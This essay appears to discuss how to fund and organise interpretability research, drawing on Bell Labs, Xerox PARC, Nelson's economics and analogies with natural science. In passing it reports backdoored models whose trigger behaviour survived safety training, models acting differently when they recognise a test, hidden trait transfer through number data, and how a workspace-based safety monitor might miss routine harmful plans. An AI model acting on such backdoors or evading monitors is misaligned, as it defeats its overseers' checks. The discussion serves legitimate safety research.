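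A manager can watch for such tricks by running a second exam that doesn't affect funding and keeping the results from the teams. Suppose a team's error falls from 20 points to 8 on the official exam, but only from 20 to 18 on the secret one. The team has mostly learned the official exam, and the manager should replace that exam. The freedom to change a milestone halfway through is one of the better reasons to choose an ARPA programme over a fixed contract. This freedom is useful only if the evaluator reports to the manager rather than the teams, and if the manager can admit that the original milestone was wrong without losing the programme.

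## Running research inside a company: Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and AI laboratories

Most of the people who can look inside a frontier model work for the company that built it. Public programmes can pay outside teams, but much interpretability research will still depend on what a few companies are willing to fund. Economists have argued since the 1950s that companies fund too little basic research. Bell Labs is the best-known exception. Xerox is the best-known example of a company that paid for great research, at its PARC laboratory, and let others profit from it, although that account is only partly true.

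### Why firms pay for too little basic research

In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), the economist Richard Nelson argued that firms turn down basic research that would be worthwhile for society because they pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. Nobody can predict which products a basic discovery will improve, and many of those products will belong to other firms. If a firm keeps the discovery secret, it loses the help of outsiders who might have developed it, but if it publishes, it helps competitors.

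Suppose a project costs $1 million and might help with ten kinds of product. For each one, there is a 20% chance of a benefit worth $2 million, so the expected benefit to society is $4 million. A firm that makes one of the products can expect $0.4 million and will refuse to fund the project. A firm that makes five can expect $2 million and may go ahead. If the chances are independent, the firm with five products also has a 67% chance of getting something it can use, compared with 20% for the firm with one.

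Nelson concluded that only firms with a wide range of products and technologies are likely to gain from basic research. These firms also need patience. If the broad firm's $2 million benefit takes ten years to arrive, it is worth only $0.77 million today at a discount rate of 10% a year, which is less than the project costs. At 5%, it is worth $1.23 million.

Almost half a century later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his original argument. His study of the transistor had led him to drop the assumption that people doing basic research take little interest in applications. He had also been wrong to think that nobody could patent scientific findings, and he worried that owners of such patents could keep other researchers out of a field.

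### What paid for Bell Labs

In the 1950s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Bell Labs, founded in 1925, did the research for AT&T and Western Electric. This description comes from *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

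Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a limited return. The local companies paid AT&T a percentage of their revenue, part of which went to research, so telephone customers paid for Bell Labs through their bills. AT&T had almost no competitors who could use the results against it, and its network needed improvements in everything from cables to switches. It therefore met the conditions in Nelson's argument, because it had many uses for research and could wait for results.

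Basic research was a small part of the work at Bell Labs. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, counted about 11,000 employees, a third of them scientists and engineers. About 85% of those developed particular devices and systems, and the other 15%, some 500 people, made up the research staff.

### From vacuum tubes to the transistor

Telephone signals fade over long distances, so telephone companies need amplifiers, which turn a weak electrical signal into a stronger copy. Until the 1940s engineers used vacuum tubes as amplifiers. The tubes were bulky, used a lot of power and wore out, and ordinary ones worked badly at the high frequencies that radio researchers began to use in the 1930s.

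Those researchers turned back to semiconductors, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals. Some semiconductor devices rectify, meaning they pass current more easily in one direction than the other. Vacuum tubes also rectify, and engineers had made them amplify by adding a third part, a grid. Several people guessed that semiconductors could amplify too.

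Physicists already had most of the theory. In 1931 Alan Wilson had published a quantum-mechanical model of semiconductors in which electrons carry negative charge and "holes", the gaps that missing electrons leave, behave like positive charges. Metallurgists at Bell had learned to make very pure crystals and add exact amounts of impurities. These impurities determine whether a crystal has more electrons or more holes, and nearly everybody ignored whichever was in the minority.

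In 1945 William Shockley, a physicist at Bell, persuaded his managers to put physicists, chemists and metallurgists in one group. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. In its early reports, the group described its purpose as advancing knowledge and listed some devices that might result, but did not mention amplifiers.

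Shockley wanted one all the same. The work then went roughly like this:

1. He calculated that an electric field applied from outside should change the number of free electrons in a semiconductor, and so control the current. In experiments the effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted, and sometimes went the wrong way.
2. John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field.
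3. To test this, Bardeen and Walter Brattain tried many arrangements. In December 1947 they put two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that connecting a battery to one contact increased the current through the other. They had an amplifier, but not of the type they had been trying to build.
4. The best explanation was that holes were flowing through a crystal in which electrons were the majority. Once Shockley saw that minority charges mattered, he worked out a better design, the junction transistor, on paper. Bell had a reliable one by 1951.

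The transistor case supports use-inspired basic research better than it supports purely basic or purely applied research. A group that only wanted an amplifier might have dropped the failed design without asking why it failed. Nelson suspects it would have taken longer to see that Shockley's theory described an amplifier if nobody had wanted one.

The Bell Labs group's starting position makes the transistor a less encouraging precedent for interpretability. Wilson's theory of semiconductors was already 14 years old and essentially right, and the group had crystals pure enough to test it on. The sparse models that Gao's group trains at OpenAI are a little like those crystals, because they are simplified and their mechanisms are easier to see, but interpretability has no equivalent of Wilson's theory. The transistor shows that a small group in a company can complete a nearly finished theory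 in two years, but starting a theory is much harder.

Nelson warns against generalising from a single success. A group at Purdue University was doing similar work and might have found the transistor itself.

### How Bell guided its researchers

James Fisk, the president of Bell Labs, told his scientists to choose their own problems. He believed there was "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". But Nelson found that managers still guided research, mainly by hiring, so Bell employed many physicists and no geneticists. A scientist could try a new field for a while, but if nothing useful came of it, managers asked the scientist to come back or leave Bell. They even asked Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves from space while studying interference, to change his line of work.

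Researchers at Bell Labs worked in the same building as the development engineers and often talked to them, but managers discouraged the researchers from taking a device further than a simple working model. Bell set up a separate development group for the transistor in 1948, and two years later that group had more people than the research group. Early transistors could change their behaviour when somebody slammed a door, and Bell spent more on fixing such problems than on the original research.

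Bell scientists published as much as those at the best universities. This helped Bell recruit, at ordinary salaries, people who would not have worked for any other company. Publishing also brought letters and visits from academic physicists working on the same questions.

### What happened when others could use Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied on AT&T's behalf, and the case ended in 1956 with a settlement called a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, free of charge.

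To measure the effect, Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 of the Bell patents with about 70,000 equally cited patents from the same years and technical fields. Over the first five years, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by 17%. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6% among large, old companies. Bell had previously charged license fees of 1–6% of the sales price, so the fee was probably not the main obstacle. Small companies may have found it hard to get a license at all.

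The increase lasted, but none of it was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues 2020, the published version of the study). AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use the patents but had nobody to sell to.

Interpretability has a similar problem. When Anthropic publishes a method, outsiders can use it on open models, but they cannot use it to audit Claude.

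The breakup of AT&T, completed in 1984, is some evidence that Bell's inventiveness did not depend on the monopoly. According to ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), patenting in the affected fields grew 19% more than in comparable ones, and Bell Labs produced as many important patents as before. But patents are a poor measure of basic science, and in 2008 Alcatel-Lucent, which by then owned Bell Labs, pulled it out of basic physics.

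### What Xerox gained from PARC

Xerox, which had made a fortune from office copiers, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 because it expected offices to rely less on paper. By the mid-1970s, researchers at PARC had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse, windows and a screen that showed pages as they would look in print. They had also invented Ethernet, which still connects computers in most offices.

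Xerox did not sell a computer based on this work until 1981. The Star cost $16,595, and it was useful only as part of a network with several other expensive machines. IBM's first personal computer appeared the same year for about a tenth of that price. Steve Jobs and his engineers had already learned from PARC by visiting in 1979, after Xerox agreed to buy 100,000 Apple shares for about $1 million. Apple's Macintosh made windows and the mouse popular in 1984. Researchers also left PARC and took their ideas with them. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, founded 3Com, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe.

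PARC also produced the laser printer, which people often leave out of the story. Gary Starkweather was working at Xerox's older laboratory near Rochester, New York, when he had the idea of using a laser to write an image directly onto a copier's drum. His manager opposed the project. Starkweather moved to PARC in 1971 and built a working printer out of a modified Xerox copier. In 1977 Xerox launched the 9700, which printed two pages a second. Laser printing became a business worth billions of dollars, and by most accounts it repaid everything Xerox had spent on PARC many times over.

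The printer succeeded where the computer failed largely because it suited Xerox's existing business. Xerox already made the drums, toner and paper feeds, and its sales staff already visited customers who printed a lot. It had no such advantages in selling computers. The management scholar Henry Chesbrough followed 35 ventures that left Xerox's laboratories and found that most of them failed or stayed small. The few that succeeded eventually became worth more than Xerox itself, usually after changing their business plans a great deal. To profit as much from keeping the ventures, Xerox would have had to find those new plans too.

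### Why large firms withdrew from science

Bell Labs and PARC belong to a period when many large American firms had laboratories that published a lot of science. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi show that company scientists in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. Over the same period, a firm's scientific publications added less and less to its stock market value, while the value of its patents held steady. Arora and colleagues tested whether firms were doing the same research but keeping it secret, and think this explains little of the decline. Inventors were still using science, but large firms had become less willing to produce it themselves.

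In a later study with Lia Sheer, Arora and Belenzon found that firms do more research when their own inventions build on it and less when their rivals' inventions do, which fits Nelson's argument.

AI companies seemed to reverse the trend by publishing a great deal in the 2010s, but they ran into the same problem. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build products that later threatened Google's search business. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to publish findings that might help competitors.

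### Bell's conditions in AI companies

Four conditions recur in the successful cases: steady funding, contact with real problems, freedom to choose questions and permission to publish. Interpretability teams at AI companies meet some of these conditions better than others.

The main strength of AI laboratories is their contact with real problems. A company's researchers can work on a new model before its release and see what goes wrong. In January 2026 a Google DeepMind team described building probes that detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short conversations failed on long ones, which the researchers might not have noticed in a purely academic test. They redesigned the probes, and Google now uses some in its public products. Gao's group at OpenAI has less contact with such problems because it mostly studies small models it has trained itself.

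Secure funding is the condition that AI companies meet least well. AT&T's customers could not switch to a rival, whereas AI companies have close competitors and depend on investors. Interpretability researchers also compete with product teams for the same computer chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which was to spend four years on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Some of the team's work survived, including the feature dictionary for GPT-4, which OpenAI published after both leaders had left. Anthropic has had an interpretability team since its founding in 2021, led by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company. Having a founder lead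 the research probably protects it better than a promise would, but that protection depends on one person.

The teams do seem to have a lot of freedom. The DeepMind team describes its move to pragmatic work as its own decision, and Gao can defend nearly the opposite strategy while working at OpenAI. As at Bell, managers probably influence the direction of research mostly through hiring.

Permission to publish is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot count the papers that a company has stopped. All three companies have published important interpretability research, including negative results. But Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally does not publish work that would speed up AI capabilities, and some interpretability findings might do that. Amodei also wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage. In Nelson's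 terms, the company would then capture more of the benefit of its research, which is a reason to expect both more funding and less sharing.

AI developers fit Nelson's exception in an unusual way. They sell a single product, but people use it for programming, law, medicine and much else, so almost any finding about how the model works could be useful to them. However, the largest benefit of safety research, avoiding a disaster, goes mainly to the public, which does not pay for it. Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 article *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, as summarised by AcaWiki, suggests that a firm may also need to do research to stay in touch with a scientific community, or to persuade a buyer such as a government that it is competent. Both motives probably apply to AI companies. The wish to look competent is the less reliable one, because an impressive demonstration may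 persuade a buyer as well as a true explanation would.

### Specialist firms

By Nelson's reasoning, a small firm with few products should avoid basic research, but a specialist such as Goodfire hopes to sell its methods to many industries. For example, it has worked on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA and developed by the Arc Institute, a biology laboratory in California. Customers like this bring it problems that Anthropic's auditors rarely see, such as finding out what a model has learned about genes. Biologists can check the answers with laboratory experiments, which is not possible for claims about a chatbot's intentions.

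Goodfire has no frontier model of its own and is funded by venture capitalists, who will eventually want a return. Nick Cammarata's work on single neurons suggests that the firm still gives its researchers room for ambitious questions. If OpenAI bought the firm, as the two companies have discussed, its researchers could gain access to frontier models, but a developer would control what they study and publish, as it does for other in-house teams. A funder that wants independent auditors should prefer that OpenAI partner with Goodfire rather than buy it.

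### Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic

The closest counterpart to Shockley's group may be Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic. He announced it in July 2025 as an "AI psychiatry" team that would study models' personas, motivations and awareness of their situation, and how these lead to strange behaviour. The team explores these open questions without the time limits that the DeepMind team sets. But it also examines new Claude models before their release, which is how evaluation awareness, one of its research interests, became part of the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

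The open-ended projects and the audits use many of the same tools. The "persona vectors" project, published in August 2025, started from a written description of a trait such as flattery. An AI system wrote instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and the researchers subtracted the average activations under the discouraging instructions from those under the encouraging ones. They used the resulting direction to predict which training data would make a model more flattering. Two months later Lindsey published an experiment in which he added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether the model detected an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Auditors who ask models about themselves need to know how unreliable the answers are, though nobody needed this result for a product.

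Bell Labs handed the transistor to a separate group once it worked, which kept the researchers free for new questions. But Anthropic releases models every few months, so audits could easily take up all of a five-person team's time. A company could avoid this by giving other staff the job of turning successful experiments into routine tests.

The other difference is that Lindsey's team helps judge its own employer's product shortly before a planned launch, whereas Shockley was never asked to decide whether AT&T could safely sell telephones. The arrangement is excellent for finding good research questions, but it is a weaker safeguard because the researchers, however honest, do not control the launch date or what the company publishes.

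### How a company laboratory goes wrong

PARC's computers failed at Xerox because no other part of the company was equipped to sell them. In an AI company, the equivalent would be an explanation that works only on models the company will never deploy. OpenAI's sparse models carry this risk because they are expensive to train. A manager can check for the problem early by asking which audit or training team would use the result and whether anyone on that team wants it. If nobody does, the research may still be worth funding, but the company should publish it or let the researchers take it elsewhere.

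Companies sometimes suppress results they could use. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built an answering machine that recorded calls on magnetic tape. AT&T's managers stopped the work because they feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. Historians learned the full story only decades later, from the company's archives. An AI company could have similar reasons to keep quiet about a method that reveals faults in its products. Before a joint project starts, an outside funder should therefore get a written guarantee of the right to publish and ask the company to state which tests it will report.

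Company laboratories most often fail gradually, as managers ask for help with one release after another until, after two years, the researchers are no longer pursuing questions of their own. Bell Labs kept about 15% of its professionals free of such requests. An interpretability team could reserve a share of its people and computing power for questions not tied to a release, and check each year whether it used them that way.

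Nelson's argument suggests that outside funders should pay for work whose benefits no company can keep to itself, such as repeating published results on open models, testing methods that several developers rely on, and looking for theories that might take ten years to find. They should not spend much on work the companies will pay for anyway, such as monitors for their own products.

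## Checking a comparison with natural science before relying on it

Researchers who want money for long-range theories that companies will not fund can rarely promise a result, so they often point to an older science that once looked just as unpromising. A reviewer must then judge how strong the comparison is, and philosophers and psychologists have developed some practical ways to do this.

### Listing what is shared, different and unknown

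In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set analogies out as tables, with one column for a familiar system and another for the system being studied. In some rows the two systems match, in some they conflict, and in the rest nobody knows yet whether they match. The economist John Maynard Keynes had called these the positive, negative and neutral analogy. A claim that somebody wants to borrow from the familiar system is always in the neutral group.

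Counting the similarities between two systems does not show whether a comparison is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) compares swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines. But swans of one colour gather in groups, and nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do too. Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared properties and the property being inferred. She also ruled out analogies in which the new system lacks an essential part of the cause.

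Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, explains that when people draw an analogy, they carry over relations between things and ignore most features of the things themselves. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, whatever their shapes. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they keep the fact that the sun is heavier than the planets, because it is tied to the orbits, and drop the fact that the sun is hotter. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity.

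A comparison between two very similar cases can still mislead if a feature they share makes the conclusion less likely. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps something could live on Mars. But Mars was more likely to support life 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and less like Antarctica than it is today, because cold makes life harder.

A reviewer can combine these ideas in five steps:

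1. Write down the result that the comparison is supposed to supply, and the decision that depends on it.
2. Work out what produced that result in the older science.
3. List the relevant properties that interpretability shares, lacks or might share.
4. Cross out every property that played no part in step 2.
5. If a remaining difference removes the cause, drop the comparison. If an important property is unknown, test it before spending much.

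Step 4 depends on the particular result. Physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved. But Carnot's limit on engine efficiency still held after that discovery, with one step of his argument changed, because the argument depended mainly on the impossibility of perpetual motion.

A shared name is weak evidence that two systems are alike. The historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". This is a good objection to borrowing a theory of brain anatomy, but it matters much less for borrowing the method of switching parts off, which only requires that researchers can do so.

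A bad comparison can also waste years of work. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms produced light much as tuning forks produce sound, so they looked for musical harmonics in the colours of that light. Quantum mechanics later explained the colours in an entirely different way.

### How networks differ from natural objects

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science". Its researchers observe and experiment as biologists do, but they study mathematical objects that people made. Physicists start with observations and look for equations, whereas interpretability researchers already have the equations and have to experiment to find out what the equations do.

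Chris Olah lists the advantages of this position in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without measurement noise, and return later to the same unchanged neurons. They can also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, which helps distinguish what the neuron detects from what tends to appear alongside it. Different laboratories can study the identical network. Olah and his collaborators all knew, for instance, that neuron 447 in one layer of the image model InceptionV1 was a car detector.

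One of his advantages, having few neurons to study, has shrunk. Image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, so the early layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain. Researchers could look at all 1,000. The language model GPT-2 XL has about 300 times as many neurons as those layers.

Exact repetition also takes some care. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. The server had grouped the requests differently each time, which changed the rounding errors. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. Training records are another advantage mainly in principle, because most developers of frontier models keep theirs private.

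Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, they should be easier to understand than living things. But people designed the training procedure, and training produced the mechanisms. A model that browses the web and uses other software is not a closed system either. Researchers still have much better access to networks than to living things. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah told neuroscientists that year that if nobody can explain language models, researchers probably cannot explain the brain either. Even if he is right, success with networks would be little evidence that researchers could explain the brain.

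The disadvantages are less familiar from natural science. Biologists can study the same species for generations, but companies replace a model within months. Companies also build models to make money, so commercial needs determine what changes next and who may study their internals. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas observing a planet doesn't change its orbit.

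Neural networks also may not follow stable laws. Every electron has the same charge, but a regularity found in today's language models may depend on a design that developers will abandon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify a further assumption, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. Physicists once had to make a similar assumption, but centuries of successful predictions now support theirs.

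### Model organisms without common descent

Biologists study flies to learn about people because both inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. In 1995 Walter Gehring's group in Basel switched on a mouse gene for eye development in parts of flies where eyes do not normally grow. The flies grew extra fly eyes there. The gene had kept its role in both lineages for more than 500 million years.

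Common descent does not justify every inference from one species to another. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody called TGN1412. Their dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Researchers later found that one type of immune cell carries the antibody's target in people but not in those monkeys. Most of the similarities between the species were irrelevant to this drug.

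Interpretability researchers use small networks in much the same way. Some networks do have a common ancestor, because developers often fine-tune several versions of one base model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the same base model on those numbers. The training raised the rate at which the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to about 60%. The effect did not appear when the two models had different bases. Researchers who draw inferences from one model to another with the same base therefore have a justification similar to the biologist's.

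Small and large models usually start from separate random weights, so the justification has to come from elsewhere. They may arrive at the same solution because they have similar designs and learn from similar text. The equivalent in biology is convergent evolution. Octopuses and humans independently evolved eyes that use a lens to form an image, but in the human eye the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells, which leaves a blind spot that the octopus does not have. Convergence is therefore better evidence of what a mechanism does than of how its parts are arranged.

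The evidence from networks looks similar. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah's team at OpenAI proposed that the same features and circuits form in different models, an idea known as universality. The team had found curve-detecting neurons in four image networks. Individual neurons match less often across language models. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 trained from five random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. SAE features are somewhat more consistent, with about 30% overlap between runs.

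Whole algorithms seem to recur more reliably. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic studied 34 language models and found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, in models of widely varying sizes. The evidence that these heads caused the models to learn from their prompts was strong for small models but only correlational for large ones. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked several circuits through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that performed a given function sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

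A planner can therefore use a small model to form a hypothesis about an algorithm in a larger one, but should not expect to find the algorithm in the same place. The tests so far also cover a limited range, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. That is a 40-fold increase, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 360 times the size of the largest model tested.

Some safety results already change with model size. Anthropic trained models to behave badly when they saw a trigger, such as the year 2024, and this behaviour persisted most through safety training in the largest models. Studying only small models would have made the training look more effective than it was. A team that relies on small models should study three sizes and write down what it expects at a fourth before testing it.

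### Removing parts to see what they do

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had barely been able to speak and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Neurologists have inferred the functions of brain regions from injuries ever since. In a neural network, researchers can remove a part by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and then put it back. Olah describes how researchers made an AI video game player blind to one kind of enemy without harming its other skills.

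The inference fails if another part takes over the work of the damaged one. A patient may recover some speech over months as the brain relearns, but a language model can compensate during the same calculation, without any learning. "Interpretability in the Wild", the 2022 paper that explained the Mary-and-John sentence, identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because eight other heads that had done little before copied the name instead.

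The same effect appeared in a larger model. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind removed single attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters and found that later layers typically compensated in part. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts during training, so dropout could not explain the compensation in this model.

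The repaired share is

r = 1 − (observed drop in the answer's score) / (the part's direct contribution to that score)

If a head adds two points to the right answer's score and removing it lowers that score by only half a point, later parts of the model have repaired 75% of the damage. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measured this repair for individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded 100%, meaning that the model overcorrected.

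Some of the repair happens because a language model rescales its activations to a standard size before calculating its output. Suppose all the parts together add 12 points to the right answer, and one head accounts for two of them. Removing the head leaves ten points, but if the removal also shrinks the activations by 5%, the rescaling raises the ten to about 10.5. This repairs a quarter of the damage, although no other part of the network has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect can repair up to 30% of a head's direct contribution.

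Other attention heads normally suppress a confident answer, and they suppress it less once it is weaker. Another team found that this accounts for 39% of the repair in the Mary-and-John task.

A lesion study of a network should therefore report each part's direct contribution as well as the effect of removing it. A part with a large contribution and a small removal effect probably has a backup. Removing parts in groups can reveal the backup, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. A team can test all of these on a small model, but on a large one it needs a hypothesis about which parts to remove together. The microprocessor study, which disabled transistors, also lacked such a hypothesis.

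### The global workspace in language models

Much of what a brain does is unconscious. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes run at the same time, and a small share of their results enters a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use them. People can then talk about these results and reason with them. A word flashed for a few hundredths of a second between two patterns can speed up a person's response to the next word, although the person reports seeing nothing. When the word stays visible slightly longer, activity suddenly spreads across distant brain regions. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a detailed version of the theory around such findings.

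In July 2026 Gurnee, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues including Jack Lindsey published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for a similar division in Claude with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates which concepts an activation makes the model ready to put into words. In simplified form, the researchers nudge an activation h and calculate how much this changes the score of a word w in the model's later output. They average the result over many texts:

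g(w) = average of ∂(score of w) / ∂h

The product g(w)·h then estimates how strongly the current activation inclines the model to use the word. Averaging over contexts captures a general tendency to express a concept rather than the effect in one sentence. But the lens misses an activation that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, because these effects average to zero.

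The lens picks out a set of representations that the researchers call the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) places it in a band of the model's intermediate layers. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) reports that it had all five properties of the human workspace that the researchers looked for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe the contents of their workspace, control them and use them in deliberate reasoning.

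| Human brain | Language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People can report and reason with a small part of what the brain processes | The J-space plays a similar role | Shared |
| Signals pass back and forth between distant regions | Signals pass through the layers once per word, although the model then reads its own output | Different |
| Conscious experience accompanies access to the workspace | Nobody knows whether there is any experience | Unknown |

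The result is good evidence for a functional similarity, and the theory helped the researchers choose which properties to test. But the result does not establish that Claude is conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience. Scientists also dispute whether the theory explains consciousness in people. In 2025 a group of laboratories tested it against a rival theory in 256 volunteers, and the results contradicted some predictions of each.

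Anthropic published several commentaries with the paper, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes them as independent perspectives. Dehaene and Naccache know global workspace theory better than almost anyone, but they also helped to invent it. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to those questions. The exchange probably improved the paper, but a reviewer should still want a test by a group with no stake in the theory or the model.

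The theory itself suggests that a safety monitor watching the J-space could miss some of a model's plans. An experienced driver can change gear without thinking about it, because practice has made the action automatic. If training has made a harmful behaviour equally routine, it might never pass through the J-space. Researchers could check this by training a planted behaviour for increasing lengths of time and recording whether the lens still detects it. Until somebody has done so, a suspicious concept in the J-space is worth investigating, but finding none should not reassure an auditor.

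### Data and theory in the discovery of DNA's structure

The workspace study started from a theory, but David Bau has suggested that biology made its greatest advance by starting from data. By one listener's account, he told a workshop that many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to work out the secret of life from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann designed an abstract machine that could copy itself but got no further with heredity. James Watson, Francis Crick and Rosalind Franklin solved the problem with X-ray data. Measurement might likewise succeed in interpretability where philosophy does not.

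A critic of this argument replied that the researchers knew from theory what to look for. In *What Is Life?* (1944) the physicist Erwin Schrödinger reasoned that a hereditary molecule must be stable, like a crystal, but cannot repeat one pattern, because it has to carry information. He called it an aperiodic crystal. Many biologists still expected the hereditary material to be protein. Crick wrote to Schrödinger in 1953 that the book had influenced both him and Watson.

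That reply is correct but gives Schrödinger slightly too much credit. His book helped to draw Watson and Crick into the field, but Oswald Avery's group identified the molecule, through experiments on bacteria published the same year the book came out. A different piece of theory mattered more at the end. In 1952 Crick and two colleagues calculated that X-rays passing through a helix make a pattern shaped roughly like a cross, so when Watson saw a cross in an X-ray picture from Franklin's laboratory, he recognised a helix. The picture also showed that neighbouring units were 3.4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) apart and that a full turn was 34 ångströms long, so each turn had to contain ten units.

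Theory without enough data also did badly. In early 1953, Linus Pauling, then the most successful builder of molecular models, published a structure for DNA with three chains instead of two.

Interpretability researchers have far more data than Franklin had, but very little theory to predict which patterns they should find. Neuroscience is a cautionary example. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that a decade of major advances in recording the brain has not produced a mechanistic theory of intelligent behaviour. Bau gave better access as one reason for optimism, but access helps only in the way X-rays did, and X-rays helped because Crick had worked out in advance what different shapes would look like. Before paying for a large set of measurements, a funder should ask which explanations each possible outcome would rule out. Early exploration cannot always meet this standard,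 but it costs much less.

### Several explanations for one network

The structure of DNA persuaded people quickly because very few structures fitted all the data. Explanations of networks are often less constrained, as a tiny example shows. Suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and calculates

x = a + b

y = the larger of 0 and a + b − 1

output = x − 2y

The network's answer is "yes" if its output is above ½, which happens when exactly one input is 1. One researcher thinks that x counts the inputs that are 1, and that the network computes whether the count is odd. Another thinks that x records whether at least one input is 1, that y records whether both are, and that the answer is "yes" when the first is true and the second is false.

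Both explanations pass the usual test of copying x or y from one run into another. The two researchers predict the same answer for all six possible combinations. They disagree when a = 2 and b = 0. The first expects "no", because 2 is even, and the second expects "yes". The network calculates 2 − 2 = 0 and outputs "no". With a = 3 and b = 0, both researchers expect "yes", but the network calculates 3 − 4 = −1 and again outputs "no".

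In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched for this problem systematically in small networks trained on logical tasks, where they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could pass the causal tests. Also in 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that the tests can go badly wrong if researchers allow a very flexible translation between network and algorithm. They perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, even though the models could not do the task at all.

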